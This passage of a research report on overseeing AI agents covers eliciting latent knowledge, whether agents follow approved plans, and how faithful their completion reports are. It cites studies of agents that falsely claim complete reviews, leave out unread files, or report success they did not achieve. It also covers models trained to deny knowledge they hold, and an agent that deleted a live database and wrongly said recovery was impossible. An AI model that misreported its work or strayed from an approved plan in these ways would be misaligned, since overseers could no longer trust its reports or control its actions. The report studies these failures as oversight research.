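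More cameras would help against simple plans, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors. But they do not want to rely on sensors, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all of them together. They also dislike an arrangement in which the owner keeps adding sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

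Developers can attach a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in words. They need correct answers to train it on, so they start with easy scenes in which a weak AI operates the vault, people can follow everything it does, and any tampering is obvious. They hope a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these scenes will also answer correctly when people can no longer tell what happened.

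At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator looks up what the predictor has computed and puts it in human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

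| Scene | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A robber clumsily covers the camera and takes it | Yes | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect fake image | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters give the same answers on every training example, so they have the same training error. Their answers differ only on scenes that people would label wrongly. If people mislabel even a few of the easy scenes, the simulator will have a lower training error than the translator, because only the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

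This does not show that training would produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is the most natural way to answer, since the predictor already models the scene. But they want a method that works however capable the model becomes, so they treat research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for any consistent case where it fails. By this standard, one believable counterexample is enough to reject a strategy, even if it would usually work. Someone who only needs a better tool for today's agents could reasonably accept a lower standard.

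### Better labels and cheaper reporters

One remedy is to find examples where observers would be wrong but somebody still knows the truth. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the scene. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software if they looked, and the operator exploits number 9. The observers think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, find no sign that anyone exploited them, and conclude that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this scene wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

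The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a better human. It checks for all one hundred flaws, finds number 9 and matches the operator's label, so the training data again fail to distinguish it from the translator. When the vault's AI later exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows, this reporter reports that the diamond is safe. AI assistants that teach people more about the world would widen the range of cases people can judge, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could still have learned things that people and their assistants had not managed to learn with a comparable amount of computing.

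Both reporters behave the same way on the training data, so developers could try to penalise something about how they work. A simulator has to work through a person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question, whereas a translator might only have to look up a fact. A penalty on computing time should therefore favour the translator. But translation may take more computation as the predictor grows. If the predictor tracks 10^13 quantities, even a simple question about the diamond may involve many of them, while the human picture stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues regard this as their most hopeful case so far, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might still let the translator use less computation than the simulator.

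"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation, when the predicted video is ready. A translator can answer once the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond, but a simulator seems to need the video. In the counterexample, the robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. The reporter can then predict that people will go on believing the diamond is safe, before the predictor has settled whether the theft happens. A reporter that says the diamond is safe at that point answers earlier than an honest one, so the penalty favours it.

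The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize for new proposals. Some proposed detecting a human simulator by its success on other tasks that involve predicting people, since it should be useful for those too. The center's *ELK prize results* responds with the counterexample of a scrambled simulator. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, some added scrambling can make the simulator useless on the extra tasks while leaving it simpler and faster than a translator. Developers then cannot use those tasks to determine which kind of reporter they have.

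### What feedback on answers cannot settle

Friedl and colleagues turned the problem into mathematics in June 2026. They distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches what the agent believes. If the agent is asked for a variable Y and has observed some information, the answer y is honest when no other value is more probable by the agent's own lights:

P(Y = y given what the agent observed) ≥ P(Y = any other value given what the agent observed)

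They prove that in suitable environments true and honest answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent, because its best guesses are always right. But rewarding true answers may not make an agent honest. In their example, an agent learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the agent could have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Its labels would differ between these two cases only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

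They call an agent of the second sort an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human. An agent is "robustly capable" if it does as well as possible on its training objective, however circumstances change within the range considered. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator. They also prove that training may still produce one if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere.

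For a perfect evaluator, the theorem shows only that training may go wrong, and it gives no estimate of how often. It also covers only training strategies that do not distinguish between agents that perform equally well. It does not apply to a strategy that favours translators for some other reason, such as their speed or what developers find inside the network. This leaves open the approach that Christiano and colleagues had tried with their penalties, though the theorem does not supply a penalty that works.

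Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Real models may not, and a network may contain nothing that corresponds specifically to "test account". Christiano and colleagues considered this kind of mismatch a core difficulty but were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining problem.

The definition of honesty is weaker than an overseer might want. An agent that thinks there is a 51% chance its call will reach the test database counts as honest if it answers "the test database". In the PocketOS deletion, where the agent later wrote that it had guessed, an honest reporter might have given the same wrong answer. The overseer would have done better to ask how likely the agent thought that answer was to be right, or whether the agent had checked.

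### Reading knowledge from internal activations

Developers can also bypass the model's answers and read its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Developers feed the model statements that people know to be true or false, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. They then use the same weights to classify new statements. More elaborate methods use a second language model to interpret the activations. Friedl and colleagues cite *Activation Oracles* (2025), in which Karvonen and colleagues train language models to explain activations in general.

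A probe that learns from human labels is itself a reporter, however, and it meets the same ambiguity. Suppose that one activation, t, is 1 when the diamond is really there, and another, s, is 1 when a person watching would think so. The probe computes:

score = a × t + b × s

In the training scenes t and s are always equal, so any weights with a + b = 1 fit perfectly. Under undetectable tampering t is 0 and s is 1, so the score is simply b. Weights of (1, 0) give a translator and (0, 1) a simulator. A common extra rule, which prefers small weights, would set both to one half and give a score of 0.5, which favours neither answer. If the network represented s twice as strongly as t, the same rule would give a score of 0.8 in favour of "still there", so the answer would depend on a detail of the network that nobody chose. Real networks are far messier, but accuracy on statements people can check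 does not rule the problem out.

Researchers can measure how well such methods work by testing them on models trained to hide a known secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model replied as if it knew the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked directly. An auditor, itself a language model, then tried to guess the secret using white-box techniques, which examine the trained model's internals, and black-box techniques, which use only its inputs and outputs.

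The most effective techniques in all settings were black-box methods based on prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The continuation often reveals knowledge that a direct question does not. For an overseer, this means that a model's denial is poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Access to the model's internals did not give the auditor the best way to find out.

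People could also understand and check these secrets. When someone else supplies the opening words of a response, the model still writes the rest, and a model that had learned to say what people would believe could keep doing so. The experiment therefore tests whether an auditor can get past a trained denial, which is easier than telling a direct translator from a human simulator.

### What remains unsolved

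Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Work since then has done more to explain the difficulty than to solve the problem. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution. They call for, among other things, practical training methods that use evidence from inside the model and studies of whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

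The Alignment Research Center has tried to do without a reporter. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example and tries to distinguish predictions by the reasons behind them. A model can predict a video of a safe diamond because the diamond will stay where it is or because somebody will tamper with the cameras, and the second kind of prediction should look anomalous in the model's internal computation. This approach avoids translating the model's knowledge into words, but the overseer would learn only that something was unusual.

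The action log already records much of what an overseer wants to know about a present-day agent, such as whether the agent read a file, ran a test or deleted a table, so this information is not latent in this sense. Eliciting latent knowledge matters for facts that no record contains, such as whether the agent has noticed that a test it passed does not measure what the user cares about.

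## Stated plans compared with the actions that followed

Approving an agent's plan achieves little if the agent then does something else. An action log lets an overseer check whether the agent did what it said it would do. Two studies from September 2026 compared stated plans with actions at scale, one on test tasks and one on the recorded work of real developers.

### Plans in a step-by-step loop

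*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on tasks from four benchmarks. Each model first wrote a plan, which the software added to the model's prompt. The model then worked in a loop known as ReAct, in which it picked an action, saw the result and picked the next. The loop did not require the model to follow the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that plans in agents' prompts are generally advice that no software enforces.

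A rule-based program then compared each plan with the log. It dropped any text that did not describe an action and searched for an action matching each remaining step. It counted the plan as kept only if every step matched in the stated order. Extra actions in between did not count against the agent. In one example, an agent plans to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine, and it is not penalized for going to one countertop before taking the mug from a second.

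| Plans kept, average of three runs | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (134 household tasks in a simulated home) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (1,341 website tasks) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (204 website tasks) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The abstract's range of 22–45% leaves out WebArena and Gemma-4's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The WebArena rates in the paper's text, 65.6–69.1%, don't match those in its table, so that row is the least certain.

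Longer plans did much worse. These are the rates for Qwen3.6:

| Steps in the plan | Under 4 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 66.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0% (few plans) |
| Mind2Web | 62.4% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| WebArena | 65.9% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |

Some of this fall is expected because missing one step fails the whole plan, and longer plans have more steps to miss. If an agent carried out each step with a fixed probability of 77%, it would complete about 31% of plans with four or five steps and 10% of plans with nine, which is close to the Mind2Web row. The fall on ALFWorld is steeper than a fixed probability would produce. One likely reason is that longer plans also tended to be more complicated. Gemma-4 followed 49% of its ALFWorld plans when they were simple sequences,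 which averaged about four steps, but under 1% when they were hierarchies of goals and subgoals, which averaged about ten. The agents also had at most 24 actions per task, so some may have run out of actions rather than abandoned the plan.

The matching program is imprecise. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld sessions and agreed on only 71. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35, and the program's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other. If the program sometimes fails to recognise a step that the agent did carry out, those misses add up over a long plan too, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The disagreement between the two people is also a problem for oversight. If they can read a plan and a complete log and still differ on whether the agent followed the plan, the plan was too loosely worded for an overseer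 to hold the agent to it.

### Software that enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built four executors, programs that decide which step comes next instead of leaving this to the model. The table gives the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 solved with each. (On Mind2Web it solved under 6% whichever executor it used.)

| Executor | What it does with the plan | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
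|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic loop | Puts it in the prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Predefined | Runs a fixed list and never revises it | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Sequential | Runs one step, then may rewrite the rest | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Hierarchical | Splits the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Search | Runs up to four rival plans and picks the best result | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

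These executors issue the plan's steps themselves, so they necessarily keep its structure, and Oota and colleagues did not score them with the matching program. But they often don't finish the plan. On ALFWorld, the predefined executor completed every step in 54–73% of tasks, depending on the model. On SWE-bench it did so in 1% of tasks, and DeepSeek-V4 completed an average of 1.4 out of 4.8 steps. Stopping partway through a plan can do more harm than never starting it. If the overseer in the account-deletion example had approved "delete the accounts, then check for mistakes and restore any", an agent that ran out of actions halfway would have deleted the accounts without checking for mistakes.

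The largest gain, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, came from search, which allows several attempts at each task. Extra attempts alone explain little of the gain, since three tries with the generic loop and no plan reached only 53%, even with the same judge picking the best. When DeepSeek-V4 chose its own executor for each task, it solved 72%. But search needs a fresh copy of the environment for every attempt, and a company would have to make such copies of its live database, so search is mostly unavailable for irreversible actions.

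The predefined executor comes closest to what an overseer might imagine they are approving. It beat the generic loop by about 8 points on ALFWorld but lost to it by 10 points on WebArena. The sequential executor completed 100% of its planned steps on ALFWorld, but it can rewrite the remaining steps after each result, so the plan it completes may not be the one it started with. The scoring guide that Oota and colleagues adapted from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) also counts an agent as adhering to its plan if it had to replan and then followed the revised plan. This is a sensible way to grade an agent, but it means an agent can get full marks for adherence after dropping the plan that somebody approved.

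The quality of a plan barely predicted whether the agent would succeed. A separate model rated ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 for quality without seeing what happened next. Within each combination of model and executor, the correlation between this rating and success lay between −0.06 and 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's plans for the generic loop scored 2.84 out of 3, and it solved 48% of the tasks. Nearly all plans scored close to the maximum, which left little variation to correlate with success, and a human expert might have distinguished between them more sharply. Still, plans in these tests usually looked competent whether or not the task went well.

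### Divergence, omission and repair in real sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied real sessions from a public collection, rather than benchmark tasks, which are artificial and whose results nobody depends on. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026, *SWE-chat*) assemble the collection from developers who install a logging tool and publish the transcripts with their code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a release with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls from 205 code repositories. The collection has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. Anthropic's Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions, and Baumann and colleagues warn that people who opt in to public logging are early adopters who may not represent other users.

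To compare prose with tool calls, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the final report to sequences of six action types: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (managing task lists and helper agents) and other. Write P, L and R for the three sequences, |P| for the number of steps in P, and LCS for the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, gaps allowed. Then:

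divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to) ÷ |L|

repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

Divergence is 0 if every planned step appears in the log in order, and 1 if none does. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. A fourth measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could rebuild. A model sees only the report and lists the types of action it implies, and its score is F1, which combines the share of listed actions that are right with the share of real actions that it listed:

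F1 = 2 × (actions in common) ÷ (actions listed + actions in the log)

Suppose an agent works on the account clean-up and leaves these records.

| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read the database settings (read); write a clean-up script (write); run it on the test database (execute); update the documentation (write) |
| Log | Read the settings (read); read the account table's layout (read); write the script (write); run it on the test database, which refuses the connection (execute); read another settings file (read); run the script on the live database (execute); count the remaining accounts (execute); read the error log (read) |
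| Report | "I wrote the clean-up script (write), ran it (execute) and updated the documentation (write)." |

The log contains three of the four planned steps in order (read, write and execute) but no second write, so divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The report mentions two of the eight logged actions, writing the script and running it once, so omission is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. From the report, a reader would list three actions, two writes and one execute. Two of these match logged actions, so recoverability is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 8), or about 0.36. All three claims in the report match the plan, but only two match the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

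The worst thing the agent did in this session was to run the script on the live database, but every divergence score would be the same if this second attempt had also gone to the test database. The scores depend on the kinds of steps the agent took and ignore their parameters, so a run on either database counts as an "execute" step.

Measured this way, the average divergence was 0.36 across the 2,646 sessions that had both a log and an extractable plan. Agents never carried out 27.7% of the steps they had stated. This figure may be too low, because a step can count as done if the agent did something else of the same type. It could also be too high, because a language model extracted the steps from the agents' prose, and 33 of the 171 steps checked by hand were not in the text. Steps that an agent never proposed could be wrongly counted as ones it failed to carry out.

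It is also unclear which text counts as the plan. Some agents wrote a formal task list, typically near the start and in terms of the user's request. Many also described their next few steps in prose, usually later, after reading the code. In the 535 sessions with both, the two overlapped little (average F1 0.275). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled them. An overseer who approves a plan in advance sees only what the agent has written by then, and some of the pooled intentions did not exist until the work was under way.

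### What the reports left out

The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Each claim can match at most one action, so a report of that length omits at least 93% of the log even if every claim is accurate. Reports therefore mention only about one action in eleven mostly because they are short. Recoverability was low for the same reason. It averaged 0.20 and was no lower in sessions where the agent had strayed from its plan.

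Counting actions can't show whether a short report conveys what matters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They wrote 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed and what risks remained, and had a model answer them. The model got 92.7% right when given the full record, but 52.0% when given only the agent's accumulated reports. The gap was still 36 points on questions that two other models both judged relevant to a supervisor. In one session, the agent had noticed that a password change could crash the site on another device for some user accounts, but its progress reports did not convey this.

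The agents could answer 93.6% of the questions when asked, so anyone who knew to ask could get the information. Human annotators found that the largest share of the missing information concerned things the report mentioned in too little detail to be useful. Merely mentioning a missing fact in the report did not improve the answers.

The repair index shows the direction of the error. Its median over all sessions was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But repair rose with divergence (the rank correlation was 0.55), and its median was positive in the sessions with the highest divergence. Part of this rise follows from the definitions. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so repair cannot be above zero. The more the log departs from the plan, the more room there is for a positive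 score. Controlling for the length of the three records, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did, does not remove this effect. But high divergence does not guarantee a positive score, so the positive median in those sessions is still evidence that the reports were biased towards the abandoned plan.

Each report contains only about four claims, so the index can take few values and is a poor measure of any single session. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also dropped one measure, in which a model judged whether the log supported each claim in a report. The model agreed with hand labels on only 56% of a sample of 99 claims (kappa 0.185), and when it disagreed, it was usually too lenient toward the agent. They therefore draw no conclusion about how often reports make false claims. All of their sessions involve programming. They considered two collections from other kinds of work, but one recorded the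 agent's actions without anything it had said, and they did not process the other in time.

### Is it bad to depart from a plan?

An agent learns as it works, so a plan written before it has read the code will often be wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite Lucy Suchman, who argued in 1987 that plans are resources people draw on when they act and do not control what they do. On this view, an agent that sticks to a bad plan is worse than one that drops it. Their data fit this view, since divergence from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (the odds ratio was 1.00, where 1 means no relationship).

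This null result is weaker than it looks. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 1.35, so the odds of a later correction could be about a quarter lower or a third higher in sessions with high divergence. The measure also can't distinguish the test database from the live one, so it could miss the very departures that people have to correct. Developers correct only what they notice. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything and 56% when they shared the writing, but the researchers could not tell whether the code was better or the users were checking less. A deleted database also would not show up as an edited line of code.

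There is also evidence that following a plan can help. Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software issues. In the standard setting, the prompt told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Agents followed this plan more closely on the issues they resolved. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, since hard issues could cause both departures and failures. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

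Two of the four stages in these human-written plans, reproducing the bug and validating the patch, are checks. An agent that skips them loses its chance to find its own mistakes, but one that edits a different file from the one it first named may have learned where the bug is. The studies do not separate these two kinds of departure, so it can be true both that departures are usually harmless and that plans help.

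A departure from the stated plan can matter to an overseer even when it helps with the task. An agent deleting accounts might retry on the live database after the test database refuses the connection. This adaptation gets the accounts deleted, but the overseer would object that they had agreed to a different plan.

### What an approved plan settles

Let k be the probability that the agent keeps to the approved plan. Then:

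risk after approval = k × (risk if the agent keeps to the plan) + (1 − k) × (risk if it departs)

Assume that a reviewer never approves a harmful plan, and that an agent that departs from its plan is as risky as one nobody reviewed, at 5%. At DeepSeek-V4's rate of keeping its plan on SWE-bench (k = 25%), the risk falls only to 3.7%. At its rate on WebArena (k = 68%), the risk falls to 1.6%. These figures probably overstate the risk in one respect, because an agent that misses one step out of six has still done most of what the reviewer approved. They understate it in another, because the matching program allowed any number of extra actions between the planned ones. An agent could therefore be counted as keeping its plan even if it also deleted something the plan never mentioned.

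In an ordinary agent loop, then, approving a plan establishes what the person wants, but the agent may or may not follow the plan. Approval is still useful for correcting a misunderstood goal. An executor that enforces the plan adds some control over the order of the steps. Neither controls the parameters of the agent's calls unless the plan includes them and something compares them with each call as the agent makes it. "Clean up the accounts" is too vague for such a check. If the plan specifies "Run the script on the test database only," the software can hold any call that names a different database and ask the overseer again.

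## Completion reports compared with the record of work

Nobody can check whether an agent's plan is true until the agent has done the work. After that, anyone who has the action log can compare it with the agent's completion report on the same task. Comparing an agent's past reports with its logs therefore provides evidence, from outside the plan itself, of how reliable its descriptions are.

The accuracy of an agent's completion reports is imperfect evidence of the accuracy of its stated plans. An agent might describe its intentions accurately and its results inaccurately, for instance because training rewarded impressive final reports. Still, if an agent often says it read files it never opened, an overseer has little reason to rely on it when it says it will check every file first.

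### Reviews that agents reported as finished

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Three of the collections are code: a billing service, an infrastructure configuration and a payments service awaiting release. The other two are 240 mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog of 519 documents. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs.

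Nothing in the set-up pushed the agents to deceive. The tasks were all feasible, whereas in some earlier studies researchers broke tools or removed files to see whether an agent would hide the problem. The prompts asked for the review and for an account of how the agent had scoped it. For the eight proprietary models, every collection also fitted within the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

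Smyth and colleagues measured coverage using lines that appear in only one file in the collection. A file counts as "touched" once any of these lines appears in the output of a tool call, whether the agent or a subagent (a helper agent that it starts) opened the file or ran a search that returned the line. Seeing only the file's name does not count. This standard is generous, since one line is enough for a whole file to count. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

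Another language model then read each incomplete run's final message and saved report, along with a list of the files the agent had not touched, and judged whether the agent had disclosed this omission.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
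| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of the reports from those runs, 80.4% were misleading: 52.8% falsely claimed a complete review and 27.5% did not mention the untouched files.

Some of the claims were plainly false. Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proof files in one run and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules, "not a sample", when it had never opened 46 of them. Reports that leave out the unread files without saying anything false are harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file does not show its contents to the agent, and it had not read 85 of the files. The agents could always have reported honestly. In one proof review, Claude Opus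 5 listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The models differed more in how they misled than in whether they misled. Among incomplete runs, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Every misleading report from Opus 5 contained an explicit false claim. Grok-4.6 made such a claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the unfinished work in 65.9%, so a check for false statements alone would have given it a good rating.

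### What a claim of completeness was worth

These measured counts allow a rough version of the earlier calculation about reassuring summaries. If every agent that touched all the files also claimed a complete review, an assumption that favours the agents, there would be 366 true claims and 409 false ones, so a claim of complete review would be true 47% of the time.

An overseer might instead accept any report that discloses no gap. At best, 988 reports pass this test, and 622 of them are for incomplete reviews, so the probability that a review is incomplete falls from 67.9% to 63.0%. A report that discloses a gap is far more informative, because the overseer learns from it that work remains and often where.

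The planted defects show what agents could miss by leaving files unread. Each collection contained one to four defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response disabled. Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues listed the lines needed to identify each defect. They confirmed that a model found the defect when given only the relevant files, that it reported nothing once the defect was repaired, and that no smaller set of files was sufficient. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the necessary lines, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

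Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. These figures don't show that the false claims caused the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where defects are hard to find. The ratio also pools tasks of different difficulty, so some of it may reflect which tasks agents left unfinished. But a reader who believes a false claim of completeness has no reason to check the work again.

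Agents gave fewer misleading reports when they worked more thoroughly, but they were no more candid about reviews they left incomplete. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to use subagents or prohibited it. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the number of misleading reports from about 276 to 183. But disclosures fell more sharply, from about 66 to 12, so the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. An agent that delegates its reading also has to rely on its subagents' summaries, much as a human overseer relies on the agent's.

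None of these percentages is a general rate for agents' work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. Their judge model gave the same verdict in all eight repetitions for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, which shows that it was consistent but not necessarily accurate.

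### Unfaithful claims in everyday work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, that developers had received while working on their own projects. They compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

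To see what such claims look like, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 that the agent conceded were wrong after a user challenged them. Some of the examples concern pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge into its code.

| Category | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although the page's add and edit controls still used the old text fields |
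| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A report of 14 pending to-do items when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One possible cause of silent audio presented as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix described as part of a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The shares total more than 100% because some claims fall into two categories. Users can challenge only what they notice, so these shares may not match those in a random sample of reports.

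In one case, a user asked an agent to bring a pull request up to date. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result, and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, while the pull request drew its changes from a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again, to what it thought was the right branch name, and nothing changed. The work reached the pull request only after the agent added the contributor's copy as a destination.

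The agent had done everything it reported, including running the tests, but it had pushed to the wrong branch. A reviewer who checked only whether the tests had passed would have accepted the work. Comparing the push destination with the branch the pull request was tracking could have revealed the error before the user found it.

A log can also lack the information needed to check a report. In another session, an agent ran a code checker with a filter that kept only the lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed the number of files and that the tool had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The log accurately recorded what the command returned, but the agent's filter had removed the lines where any problems would have appeared.

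Correcting an unfaithful report took users an average of 4.3 more turns of conversation. The recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes (median 5.6), which excludes the time users spent reading and thinking.

### Checking the claims automatically

Few overseers will compare every sentence of a report with a log, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, to make the comparison. It receives the report and the log that precedes it, picks out the claims it can check, and returns a verdict on each with the relevant evidence. It is not given later events, such as a complaint from the user. The baseline was the same model, given the same records and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

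The published percentages imply the following counts for 2,356 claims, of which about 484 were unfaithful.

| Method | Claims flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Unfaithful claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 463 | 421 | 42 | 63 |
| Simple request | 367 | 289 | 78 | 195 |

Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 90.93% were unfaithful (its precision), and it flagged 86.98% of all the unfaithful claims (its recall). About 20.5% of all the claims were unfaithful, compared with 3.3% of those FaithDetector let through and 9.8% of those the simple request let through. FaithDetector's reduction in risk is much larger than OverclaimBench's figures suggest an overseer would get by reading the reports alone, although the two studies measured different things.

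The result is also much better than for the similar claim check that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich dropped as unreliable. The studies used different models and labelling rules, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels and the detector may share errors. Also, a false claim would not count as missed if nobody had extracted it from the report.

Some of FaithDetector's false alarms occur because it requires too much evidence. In one session, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had not existed beforehand, the command had succeeded, and that command normally creates the file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. An overseer might want this strictness for a deletion in a live database, but would soon tire of it on routine work.

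### What developers noticed and what they could not check

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of these episodes, or roughly 3,600, the agent had misreported its own work. That percentage is a share of episodes, not of sessions, and it excludes every false report that the developer believed. Yang and colleagues, who developed their initial categories from Tang and colleagues' annotations, needed their separate random sample to include reports nobody had challenged.

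Complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Agents may have improved faster at writing code than at describing it, but developers also moved towards command-line agents, where misreporting was more common (26.66% of episodes, against 20.36% in code editors). The share also rose within each kind of tool, but neither rise was statistically significant, so the change of tools could account for much of the trend.

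In about nine out of ten episodes, across all types of complaint, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. The Replit incident of July 2025 was more serious because the agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database and then wrongly told him that a rollback would not work.

A log could have confirmed the deletion, but it could not have refuted the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. The way to test that claim was to attempt the recovery. If Lemkin had taken the agent's word, he might have given up data that he could still get back. An overseer comparing a report with a log therefore has to notice which statements the log can settle. It can settle statements about what the agent did, such as "I ran the tests," but usually not statements about what is still possible, such as "there is no way to undo this."

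### Mistakes, training incentives and deception

A false report may be an honest mistake. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software that almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. A malformed request produced an error message but a breach of company policy did not, so an agent that broke policy had no evidence against its report. The researchers found the failure only by running their own check.

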